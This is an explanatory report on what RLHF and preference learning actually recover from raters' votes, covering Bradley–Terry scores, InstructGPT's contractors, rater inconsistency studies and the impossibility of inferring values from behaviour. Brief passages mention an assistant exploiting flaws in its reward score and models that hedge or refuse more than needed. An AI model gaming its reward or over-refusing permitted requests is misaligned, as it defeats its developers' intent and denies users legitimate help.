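# Whose preferences does preference learning recover? Inferring stated versus true user values

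## What does preference learning estimate, and whose judgments go into it?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that builds a numerical model of what people want from the judgments they give or the choices they make. Developers of AI assistants rely on it because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. No short program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, for example, but a person who reads two drafts can usually say which she prefers. With enough of these comparisons from enough people, a developer can fit a model that scores answers, then train a system to write answers that score higher.

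The score might measure what the people asked would say they want, or what they would want after more thought. It might also be an average that matches no one's preferences, or mostly reflect what the developer told those people to look for. These possibilities are hard to separate because of how the score is learned.

### From votes to a trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of a software agent's behaviour and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as incomparable. The researchers left incomparable pairs out of the data. OpenAI later applied the idea to its language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in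 unusual detail.

The team began with GPT-3, which could only continue text in the manner of the internet. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For some 33,000 prompts, raters then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, though the team dropped ties. The team then fitted a reward model to these pairs. This is a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters tend to prefer. Finally, the assistant answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to raise its scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model limited how much the assistant could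 exploit flaws in the score.

The reward model replaces the human raters in that last stage, so anything they cared about that its score doesn't capture has no further influence.

In this report, a rater is anyone whose comparisons or scores train or evaluate the system, whether a paid annotator or a user who clicks a thumbs-up. The designer is whoever chooses the raters, words the questions and decides how to turn their judgments into a score.

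RLHF is closely related to an older problem, inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a goal and searches for behaviour that achieves it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Someone who drives the slow coast road every day, when the motorway is free, presumably values something about the coast. This inference depends on the behaviour being optimal, since a driver who had never heard of the motorway would take the same road. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) classes RLHF as a method of this kind, with the raters' verdicts as the observed behaviour. It also includes direct preference optimisation, a later variant that skips the separate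 reward model and adjusts the assistant directly from the pairs. This variant still assumes that a hidden reward governs the raters' verdicts.

### What a score difference of 1.0 means

To get from votes to scores, designers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and makes the chance that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the gap between the scores:

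$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. As the 2017 paper points out, chess ratings work the same way. The difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, and 73 choose A. Fitting means finding the gap that makes this record most probable, and that is the gap at which the predicted share equals the observed one:

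$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.0$$

Preference data determine only the difference between two answers' scores. Scores of 5 and 4 fit the data exactly as well as scores of −1 and −2, so Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, setting the average score of the contractors' own answers to 0.

The size of a gap reflects how often raters chose A, not how strongly they preferred it. If 99 out of 100 raters find A slightly better, the gap is 4.6. If raters feel strongly about a pair but split 73 to 27, the gap is only 1.0. Interfaces can ask how much better one answer is, and an early one at Anthropic used an eight-point scale. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting.

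The 73 votes for A could come from very different sets of raters. Each rater might find the two answers close and have a 73% chance of picking A on any given reading. Or 73 raters might pick A every time and the other 27 pick B every time. Or all 100 might prefer B on reflection but vote in a hurry, and 73 of them pick A because it opens by praising the reader.

The record is identical in every case, so the fitted gap is always 1.0. More votes of the same kind, even ten thousand, would make that estimate more precise but would not clarify what it means.

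Recording who cast each vote and showing the same pair to the same rater several times would help somewhat to distinguish waverers from committed raters, since only the waverers would contradict themselves. This assumes that raters have settled preferences to repeat, which is doubtful. A standard reward model doesn't receive this information. Its input is a prompt and two answers, and in the InstructGPT project most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, to reduce costs. The effect of flattery is harder to detect, because hurried raters who vote repeatedly produce the same pattern of votes as waverers. To expose it, the designer would have to ask again under other conditions, with more time or with the praise removed, and then decide that the second verdict is the one that counts, which more ratings can't settle.

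Training then magnifies the gap. In the InstructGPT set-up the assistant maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability it now gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, π₀ is the probability before this stage, and β, the strength of the penalty, was 0.02. (One version added a term to protect performance on standard language tests.) A little algebra shows that at the optimum the odds of A over B grow by a factor of e raised to the gap divided by β. Here that is e⁵⁰, a number with 22 digits. Real training stops far short of the optimum, but the direction is plain enough: a 73% share of the votes pushes the assistant towards giving A nearly always, including to the people who always wanted B.

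### Senses of "what she really wants"

Most people who hear the flattery case will say that the raters really want B. "Really" can mean several things here, and whether the claim is true can depend on which meaning is intended.

A stated preference is what a person says she prefers when asked, and a rating is one form of it. A revealed preference is what an observer infers she prefers from her choices. An idealised preference is what she would want if she were better informed, reasoned better or had reflected for longer. Welfare-based accounts are based on what is good for her rather than what she wants. Writers use "true preference" for almost any of these when contrasting it with what a person said or did.

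*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things with which a designer might align an AI system: a person's instructions, her intentions in giving them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests or well-being, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. Following instructions literally can go wrong, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Following intentions works better, but a person can intend something foolish or cruel.

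Designers are drawn to revealed preferences because behaviour can be observed, a system can act on it without waiting for orders, and welfare economics has long studied the approach. Gabriel's practical objections concern what can be inferred from behaviour. Many different goals would explain the same behaviour, so an observer has to make contestable assumptions about how rational the person is. Everyday behaviour is also a poor guide to rare situations such as emergencies, where a mistake may matter most.

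The deeper layer of the problem is why inferred preferences should have any authority, even when the inference succeeds. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, or because they discount the future too steeply. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, and a system that counted these automatically would make other people's freedom depend on them. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Someone who has lived with deprivation and little hope may come to want less than she would have wanted in better conditions, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A system that served her wants faithfully would then help keep her deprived.

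These objections also apply to ratings, to varying degrees. Adaptation and self-harm are concerns when a user rates answers to her own questions, but much less so when a paid stranger rates answers that won't affect her. The stranger's ratings have other weaknesses.

Using informed preferences removes errors that come from bad information or bad reasoning. But Gabriel points out that someone then has to apply a corrective filter to what they observe, so the method is no longer purely empirical. The filter also doesn't remove every bad aim. On Hume's view of reason, a fully informed and perfectly logical person can still want to hurt herself or somebody else. Well-being is a better guard against both kinds of harm, and Gabriel thinks people disagree about its core less than philosophers' disputes suggest. But theft may be in my interest even though I am not entitled to steal. Gabriel ultimately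 favours principles that people with differing moral beliefs could endorse as fair, which makes the problem political rather than one of measurement.

The flattered raters want A on the stated and revealed accounts, since they said so and chose it, but they want B on the idealised account. On a welfare-based account, it depends on how the answers affect them. A compliment may cheer someone up without doing harm, or it may encourage her to pursue an unsound business plan. So a claim that RLHF captures or misses what users truly want has little content unless it is tied to one of these accounts.

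### The people behind InstructGPT's ratings

Ouyang and colleagues describe what their method aligns the model to in two ways. In their introduction, they say it is "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers. Later they write that they align to inferred user intention, "for simplicity". Both descriptions are accurate, because the team told raters to work out what the person who wrote each prompt had wanted. Each rating was therefore the rater's stated preference, based on a guess about someone else's wishes. Raters had only the text to go on, and the team acknowledges that they could guess wrong.

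About 40 contractors did the work, hired through the freelance platform Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

OpenAI's researchers chose labelers partly because their judgments matched the researchers' own. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the team compared the results with its own labels, using 75% agreement on each task as a soft cutoff. This was sensible, since the team wanted people who would notice harmful content, but it meant that the researchers' judgment shaped the sample before the labelers provided any preferences for training.

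While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues instructed raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were "what we really care about". The same rater could therefore prefer one answer in the first phase and another in the second without changing her mind. The finished model also hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. If they are right, the model's caution came partly from the instructions rather than from the raters' own preferences.

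Even after selection and briefing, two raters agreed on a comparison only 72.6% of the time. (The 73% in the earlier example was a different quantity, the share of votes for A.) If every pair had divided the raters in the same proportion, and they had voted independently, 72.6% agreement would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16. But some pairs were surely easy and others close to even, and the average doesn't show how many there were of each. A second, unscreened group of raters agreed among themselves slightly more often, at 77.3%, and also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. Reward models trained on some raters' choices predicted other raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The result was thus not peculiar to the 40 contractors. But the second group came from the same vendors, so we can learn little from its judgments about people who would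 never take such a job.

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", the team adds OpenAI's customers to the list. The customers' prompts determined what the raters saw. A customer may want an assistant that keeps people on a platform longer than they would like. Most customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The team does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

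### What developers disclose now

The mix of judgments has changed since InstructGPT. Anthropic says in its notice on how it trains its Claude models that human reviewers compare several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. It combines these ratings with training on written principles, for example through Constitutional AI, in which a model does part of the rater's work by judging answers against a list of principles. Claude's constitution includes individual well-being among its values. In Gabriel's terms, the same model is therefore trained on both human ratings and a welfare standard that the company wrote. Anthropic does not say how much weight each receives.

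OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users, human trainers and researchers as sources of data, and mentions a growing use of synthetic data, such as machine-written prompts. It does not break the data down by source or describe AI graders. Some of what developers call preference data involves no preference. Lambert describes pairs that a program labels automatically, ranking a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one.

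Outside attempts to learn more have had little success. California's law AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had responded with general categories, including human evaluators. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, gives "Not disclosed" for the main sources of human-generated data, the instructions given to the workers, and their pay and location. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average transparency score across 13 companies fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. The researchers had revised the questions and added new companies in between, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but most companies scored in both years did worse.

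The most important gap here is in the instructions given to raters. Lambert notes that the instructions a developer and its data vendor agree on are normally kept private, so outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects what its raters were told. Developers may not always know what raters were told either. After a list of trusted and banned websites leaked from Surge AI, a vendor involved in training Claude, Anthropic said it had no knowledge of the document, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Surge AI had reportedly drawn up the list independently, which would mean the vendor was doing part of the designer's job.

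## Do raters have settled preferences for their ratings to record?

A designer who fits a reward model to raters' votes assumes that each rater already had a preference and that her vote records it. Survey researchers and psychologists have had reasons to doubt this kind of assumption since the 1960s. People readily answer questions they have never thought about, and their answers can depend on how the question is asked. If raters of AI answers do the same, then some of the votes used to fit a reward model don't reflect preferences the raters had before voting.

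### Answers without opinions, and opinions made on the spot

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answers poorly predicted the later ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF and describe such answers, called non-attitudes, as essentially random. People give them when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. When a survey adds a "don't know" option, the distribution of answers changes dramatically.

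People who answer the same question differently at different times may have changed their minds rather than lacked an opinion. But changes of mind accumulate, so their answers should agree less as the time between them grows, whereas random answers agree equally badly over any interval. A real opinion should also predict what a person does and what she thinks about related questions, which answers given without an opinion (non-attitudes) don't.

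The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied a different kind of instability in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971). They had people choose between gambles and also put a price on each. Suppose, for illustration, that one gamble gives a 90% chance of winning $4 and another a 10% chance of winning $40. Someone may choose the first but put a higher price on the second. These preference reversals are systematic. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

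If people carried a complete ranking of gambles in their heads, both questions would reveal the same one. Slovic later argued that they often have no such ranking and build a preference when the question arrives, from whatever considerations stand out at that moment. The result is a constructed preference. (Welfare economists face the same difficulty, because they need to know which of the two answers to count.)

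Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference gives the designer some information about what a rater values, since the considerations behind it are the rater's own. But it may change with the rating format. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers against each other, while other projects have people score each answer out of 100. If raters judge answers the way people judge gambles, the two formats could put the same answers in opposite orders.

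### One greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100

Checking raters for such instability is hard because developers rarely ask the same person to judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that allow this check. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and scored the replies on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100.

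The team used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The similarity threshold was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated an identical prompt twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

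Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers think one prompt is worse than the other. For example, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asks the same about 14- to 16-year-olds. A rater who scores those two prompts 15 points apart may be showing good judgment. The team's stricter count is 11.6%, which includes only gaps above 30 points on equivalent prompts and gaps above 15 points in the wrong direction on the others.

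The PRISM figure evidently depends a great deal on which pairs are counted. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had both the same prompt and the same reply, so in the other 71 the person might have had a reason to give different scores. But an appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for a much wider pool of about 44,000 pairs.

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in which the same person's scores differed by 15 to 90 points even though the prompt, reply and model were identical. In the best example, one person scored a reply to "Hello" that greets the user and offers help 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person gave both 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache.

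Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by what they thought had gone wrong. They counted a case as a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible preference behind it, as with the greeting. A cautious reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person. The team called this a constructed preference because the reply can seem balanced or evasive. A reply that merely repeated the user's prompt got 47 and then 1 from the same rater. The team attributed this to a measurement problem, since the rater had probably not read the reply the first time. They thought only one case showed a real but unsettled preference.

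| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement error | Real but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

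The 57% in the non-attitude column is a share of the 44 cases the team selected because their scores conflicted, so it doesn't estimate how many of all PRISM ratings lack a preference. The team acknowledges that the rate among consistent ratings is unknown. They also sorted the cases using their own judgment of what someone could plausibly care about. They cite the strong link between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they used content to help assign the categories, so some of that link was bound to appear.

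Some of the swings may have arisen because PRISM users were comparing rival replies. A plain greeting might earn 50 next to a livelier one and 100 next to a broken one. Identical replies turn up mostly where models have stock phrases, which is why 18 of the 44 cases are pleasantries and only four involve ethics or politics. The PRISM cases therefore provide little evidence about raters' judgments on values, which are what Ghafouri and colleagues are most worried about.

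PluriHarms is more informative. Three of its seven prompt pairs express what the team considers the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 observations on these pairs, the rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. The share was 24.2% for two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person scored the first at 100 and the second at 0. It was only 5% for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

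One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could disagree. For example, the second reactor prompt mentions maximising power output, which might sound more like engineering than sabotage. The team also ran a follow-up survey on wording, but it had only 15 participants, so the 13% who shifted by 15 points or more were two people.

### Dropping the inconsistent raters makes the verdicts stricter

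One response is to leave out unreliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tried a version of this on PluriHarms and reported that it reversed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. Verdicts tended to shift toward "harmful", since the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

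This part of the study measures inconsistency differently. The team grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of her scores picked at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means she gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much her scores vary.

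A rater's scores can vary within a theme without contradicting each other. A rater who carefully separates a mild question about privacy from an alarming one will have high variance within the theme, while one who scores anything to do with privacy at 95 will have almost none. The scale's upper limit may also account for part of the correlation, because someone who scores nearly every prompt on a theme close to 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's usual variance only partly corrects for this.

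An appendix reports a simulation that drew five raters at a time. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when the raters came only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. Panels of five are small, so some borderline verdicts would probably have changed whichever half the team had kept.

Even with these reservations, the result matters because this filter could change whose preferences a system learns. A developer who applied it before training would seem to be doing routine data cleaning, and the resulting system would probably refuse more requests. But the raters disagree about how harmful the requests are, and the filter would give more weight to the strict ones without anyone having argued that they are right. The team also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. The developer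 would therefore be removing a view about harm without removing any recognisable group of people, and checking the demographics of the remaining raters wouldn't reveal it.

Ghafouri and colleagues call a preference "genuine" if, roughly, it stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits with her related attitudes. These are sensible tests of whether a preference is settled, but they don't establish that settled preferences deserve more weight. A thoughtful person may waver because she sees both sides of a question, and so fail tests that a dogmatic person would pass. The team accepts part of this point. They say that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

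Ghafouri and colleagues leave open the empirical question of whether filtering produces a better reward model. The obvious test is how well the model predicts ratings it hasn't seen, but a model trained on the consistent raters has an advantage if those ratings come from consistent raters, and a disadvantage if they come from everyone.

### Would averaging, or a better model of noise, be enough?

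The usual reply is that individual ratings have always been noisy and that averaging over many of them removes the noise. PluriHarms allows a rough test of this. In one of its equivalent pairs, both versions ask how security researchers take an app apart to find its weaknesses. Although 22.2% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences largely cancelled out.

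On the reactor pair, a similar share of raters swung by more than 30 points, but the average was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other. Recruiting more raters would make both averages more precise but leave them about 15 points apart. Averaging therefore cancels out swings in random directions but not an influence that shifts many raters in the same direction.

Raters who have no preference can also distort votes between two answers. Imagine 100 raters, of whom 60 have a view, and 54 of those 60 prefer A. On their votes alone, the Bradley–Terry gap between the answers is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the other 40 choose at random and split evenly, A wins by 74 to 26 and the gap shrinks to about 1.0. The model still ranks the answers correctly, but it underestimates the preference among raters who have one. Raters without a view may instead share a habit, such as picking the longer answer.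 If all 40 do so and the longer answer is B, A's lead falls to 54 against 46, a gap of 0.16. If 50 of the 100 raters voted this way, and nine in ten of the others still preferred A, B would win by 55 to 45.

A defender of the reply can accept this and propose a richer noise model, with terms for how erratic and how lenient each rater is, and for how each item or wording shifts the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but object that a single noise model loses the difference between a response with no information about values and one that is informative as long as the wording stays fixed.

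I think the reply is stronger than that objection suggests, because a model with enough terms could represent both kinds of response. Its real weakness is that someone has to decide which influences on a rating count as error before the model can remove them. A model can estimate that one wording of the reactor request adds 15 points, but the scores don't show whether people's real view of the request is nearer 80 or nearer 65, or whether the two wordings are different requests that deserve different scores. Likewise, a designer can subtract the effect of length, but some raters do want longer answers. The taxonomy of Ghafouri and colleagues needs the same kind of decision, as their sorting of the 44 cases showed.

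Carelessness might also explain some of the instability, but the team says that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are steady on clear-cut items. The cause makes little difference for training, because a careless vote doesn't reflect a preference either. In practice, the problem is worth measuring routinely. The team suggests that 5–8% of each rater's items should be repeats, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That seems like little extra work to learn which topics produce unstable ratings.

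### A steady rating may not be about values

A rater who passes every test and gives the same verdict each time has a settled preference between the two answers, but that preference may not concern anything one would call a value.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects, where one would most expect values to decide the vote. They used a language model to classify the reasons users gave for their preferences. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the values in the answer, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual accuracy and 17.4% fluency. People often gave several reasons. Mentions of values did not rise steadily as the two answers differed more in the values they expressed. Values came up in 5.7% of the feedback for the quarter of pairs closest in values,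 and in 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% for the successively more different quarters.

Users don't write down every reason for a rating, and one who calls an answer helpful may partly mean that it shares her outlook. The 11.4% figure covers only explicit mentions, so it could be well below the true influence of values. Still, a designer who treats the scores from these conversations as a record of users' values is assuming something that most users didn't say.

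Knowing a person's reason may not reveal what they prefer either, since people use the same word for different things. In PRISM's opening survey, participants described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded all 1,500 responses. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Most people who asked for it wrote only something like "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained what they meant, some wanted the facts from all sides so that they could make up their own minds, some wanted expert consensus or reliable sources, and others wanted knowledge that is unpopular or that political correctness suppresses. On a question where expert consensus is unpopular or contested, these people would vote for different answers and all give truthfulness as their reason.

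A repeat test can't detect when raters interpret a criterion differently, because each rater can apply her own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. The raters' disagreement then looks like a difference in preferences, but it may only reflect vague instructions.

Users can also vote against a value they hold. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked 50 PRISM conversations. Nine of the 12 replies that made factual claims contained at least one error, and two users had picked the option with the most mistakes. Users weren't always aware of the errors, so someone who cares a great deal about truth could still cast a vote that trains a model away from it. In another conversation, a user dismissed accurate replies about Covid vaccines as propaganda.

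Two cases can't show how common such votes are. The survey is also limited, because two people coding the same responses agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the responses show what came to mind first rather than considered views. But the variety of meanings is visible in the participants' own words and doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

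Yao and colleagues recommend asking people directly about their values. To build their dataset, Re³Culture, they asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to rank the values at stake in a concrete situation and then write an answer. This reveals differences that a vote would hide. For example, two participants both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the one from Singapore cared about accuracy, while the one from China cared about public safety and social order.

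But the ranked values may be partly constructed too. The same participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted how they would order two values in a particular situation only about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yao and colleagues take this as a reason to ask about situations rather than principles, but it could equally mean that people work out their priorities as each situation comes up. A language model judged that 95.3% of the written answers fitted the writer's ranking, but 84.5% still fitted when the researchers swapped the top two values. And since people wrote each answer just after ranking the values, the match can't show that the ranking or the answer would be the same a month later.

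### When both answers are fine

Raters may also have a clear opinion that a comparison cannot record. If someone asks when Malaysia became independent, it is reasonable to answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that a vote between the two answers records one winner, though a rater may think both are good.

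Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge machine-written answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. For each prompt, three people marked three answers as acceptable or not, with a short reason. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each won approval from two or more raters. Chua and colleagues call the extra answers a hidden consensus, because a method that keeps only the favourite would discard them.

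The 79% doesn't show much consensus by itself. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each of them had accepted answers independently at that rate, without regard to content, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. Their written reasons do suggest that they weren't accepting answers blindly.

A simpler count is more persuasive. In 225 of 321 cases (70%), the same participant accepted more than one answer to a prompt. Participants may still have preferred one of those answers, but Chua and colleagues didn't ask. If they had no preference, a forced choice would have made them invent one, and the reward model would have been trained on it as though it were real. Some interfaces let raters avoid this, but the reward models weren't trained on the incomparable pairs in the 2017 experiments or the ties in InstructGPT's rankings, even though these may have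 been some raters' most accurate responses.

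## Can a person's values be inferred from her behaviour alone?

Even if better data cured the instability of ratings, a person's behaviour alone wouldn't reveal her values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this holds even if her preferences are perfectly settled and an observer knows what she would do in every situation she could face. The observer would also need to know how good she is at getting what she wants, which can't be determined from her behaviour either.

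### Any wants fit any behaviour

A person's policy π is what she does in every situation. Her reward function *R* scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1 by how much she wants to take it. Her planner *p* is the way she turns wants into actions, including her reasoning, habits, biases and mistakes. It takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

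The observer knows the person's policy π and is trying to infer her reward function *R*. Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* for which *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so that *p*(*R*) = π for every *R*. Her behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

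That planner is a mathematician's trick, but more familiar ones cause the same trouble. Take someone who orders cake at every lunch:

| What she wants | How her wants lead to an order | Her order | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | She picks what she wants most | Cake | Keep the cake coming |
| To avoid cake | She picks what she wants least | Cake | Take cake off the menu |
| Nothing in particular | She repeats yesterday's order out of habit | Cake | Nothing, since any lunch will do |
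| Good health | She gives in to whatever looks most tempting | Cake | Put the cake out of sight |

All four rows predict the same orders, so observing more lunches wouldn't show which one is right, even though each calls for a very different kind of help.

Watching her outside the café doesn't settle what she wants, because her policy π already includes what she does at home and what she tells her friends. If she hides the biscuits at home and tells her friends she wishes she could stop, most people would conclude that she has weak willpower. But a woman who loves cake, and whose planner makes her hide biscuits and complain about herself, would do all the same things. She would be very odd, but rejecting this explanation for that reason assumes something about how people's wants show in their behaviour. Ratings have the same problem, because ticking "better" is also an action, and it depends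 on the rater's planner as well as on what the rater wants.

In a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered an "easy" version of the problem, in which the observer has unlimited computing power and complete data on what a person would do. He argued that inferring her values would still be hard because the observer would have to model her mistakes.

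### The price of guessing wrong

An assistant that doesn't know what she wants might at least try to limit the damage. Its regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved for her and the result it did achieve. If *V* is the expected total reward and σ is the assistant's own policy, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R) = V^{*}_{R} - V^{\sigma}_{R}$$

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. Whatever the assistant does,

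$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\sigma', R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma', R)$$

so some reward function makes its policy at least half as bad as the worst blunder possible. It is easy to see where the half comes from. A policy that earns *V* under *R* earns −*V* under −*R*, so its regrets under the two add up to the whole gap between the best and the worst policy for *R*. At least one of them must be half the gap or more.

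Suppose getting cake is worth 1 to the diner if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't, and going without is worth −1 if she wants it and 1 if she doesn't. An assistant that always brings cake has a regret of 0 if she wants it and 2 if she doesn't. An assistant that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

The bound doesn't measure how likely the bad case is. An assistant that considers perverse cake-haters rare will do much better on average, but it can't have learned from behaviour alone how rare they are.

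### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Several theories often fit the same data, and scientists tend to break the tie by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Impossibility results like Theorem 1 usually lose their force once simplicity counts. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them (their Kolmogorov complexity). Three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, turn out to be about as simple as a compatible pair can be:

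- (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0): she wants nothing, and her planner is just her behaviour written out.
- (*p*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>π</sub>): she wants exactly what she does. *R*<sub>π</sub> gives 1 to the action she takes in each situation and 0 to all others, and the greedy planner *p*<sub>g</sub> picks the action with the highest immediate score.
- (−*p*<sub>g</sub>, −*R*<sub>π</sub>): she wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the action with the lowest score.

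These pairs are simple because every compatible pair already contains her behaviour. Apply *p* to *R*, and π comes out. A few extra lines therefore turn a program for the pair into a program for π, and a few more turn π into any of the three. For every compatible pair,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\leq\; K(p, R) + c$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program and *c* is a small constant. The other two degenerate pairs obey the same inequality.

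The first three rows of the cake table have these forms. "She wants cake and chooses well" sounds sensible because the table covers only one kind of choice. Applied to her whole life, the same explanation would imply that she wanted everything she ever did, including misreading the menu and leaving her bag on the train.

A sensible account would record where she goes wrong and by how much, which probably takes a longer program. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need details like that for every bias she has. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgments, so someone has to make many choices that π doesn't determine. But they only conjecture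 that a sensible account takes a longer program, because proving it would require a precise definition of "sensible", which would come close to solving the problem.

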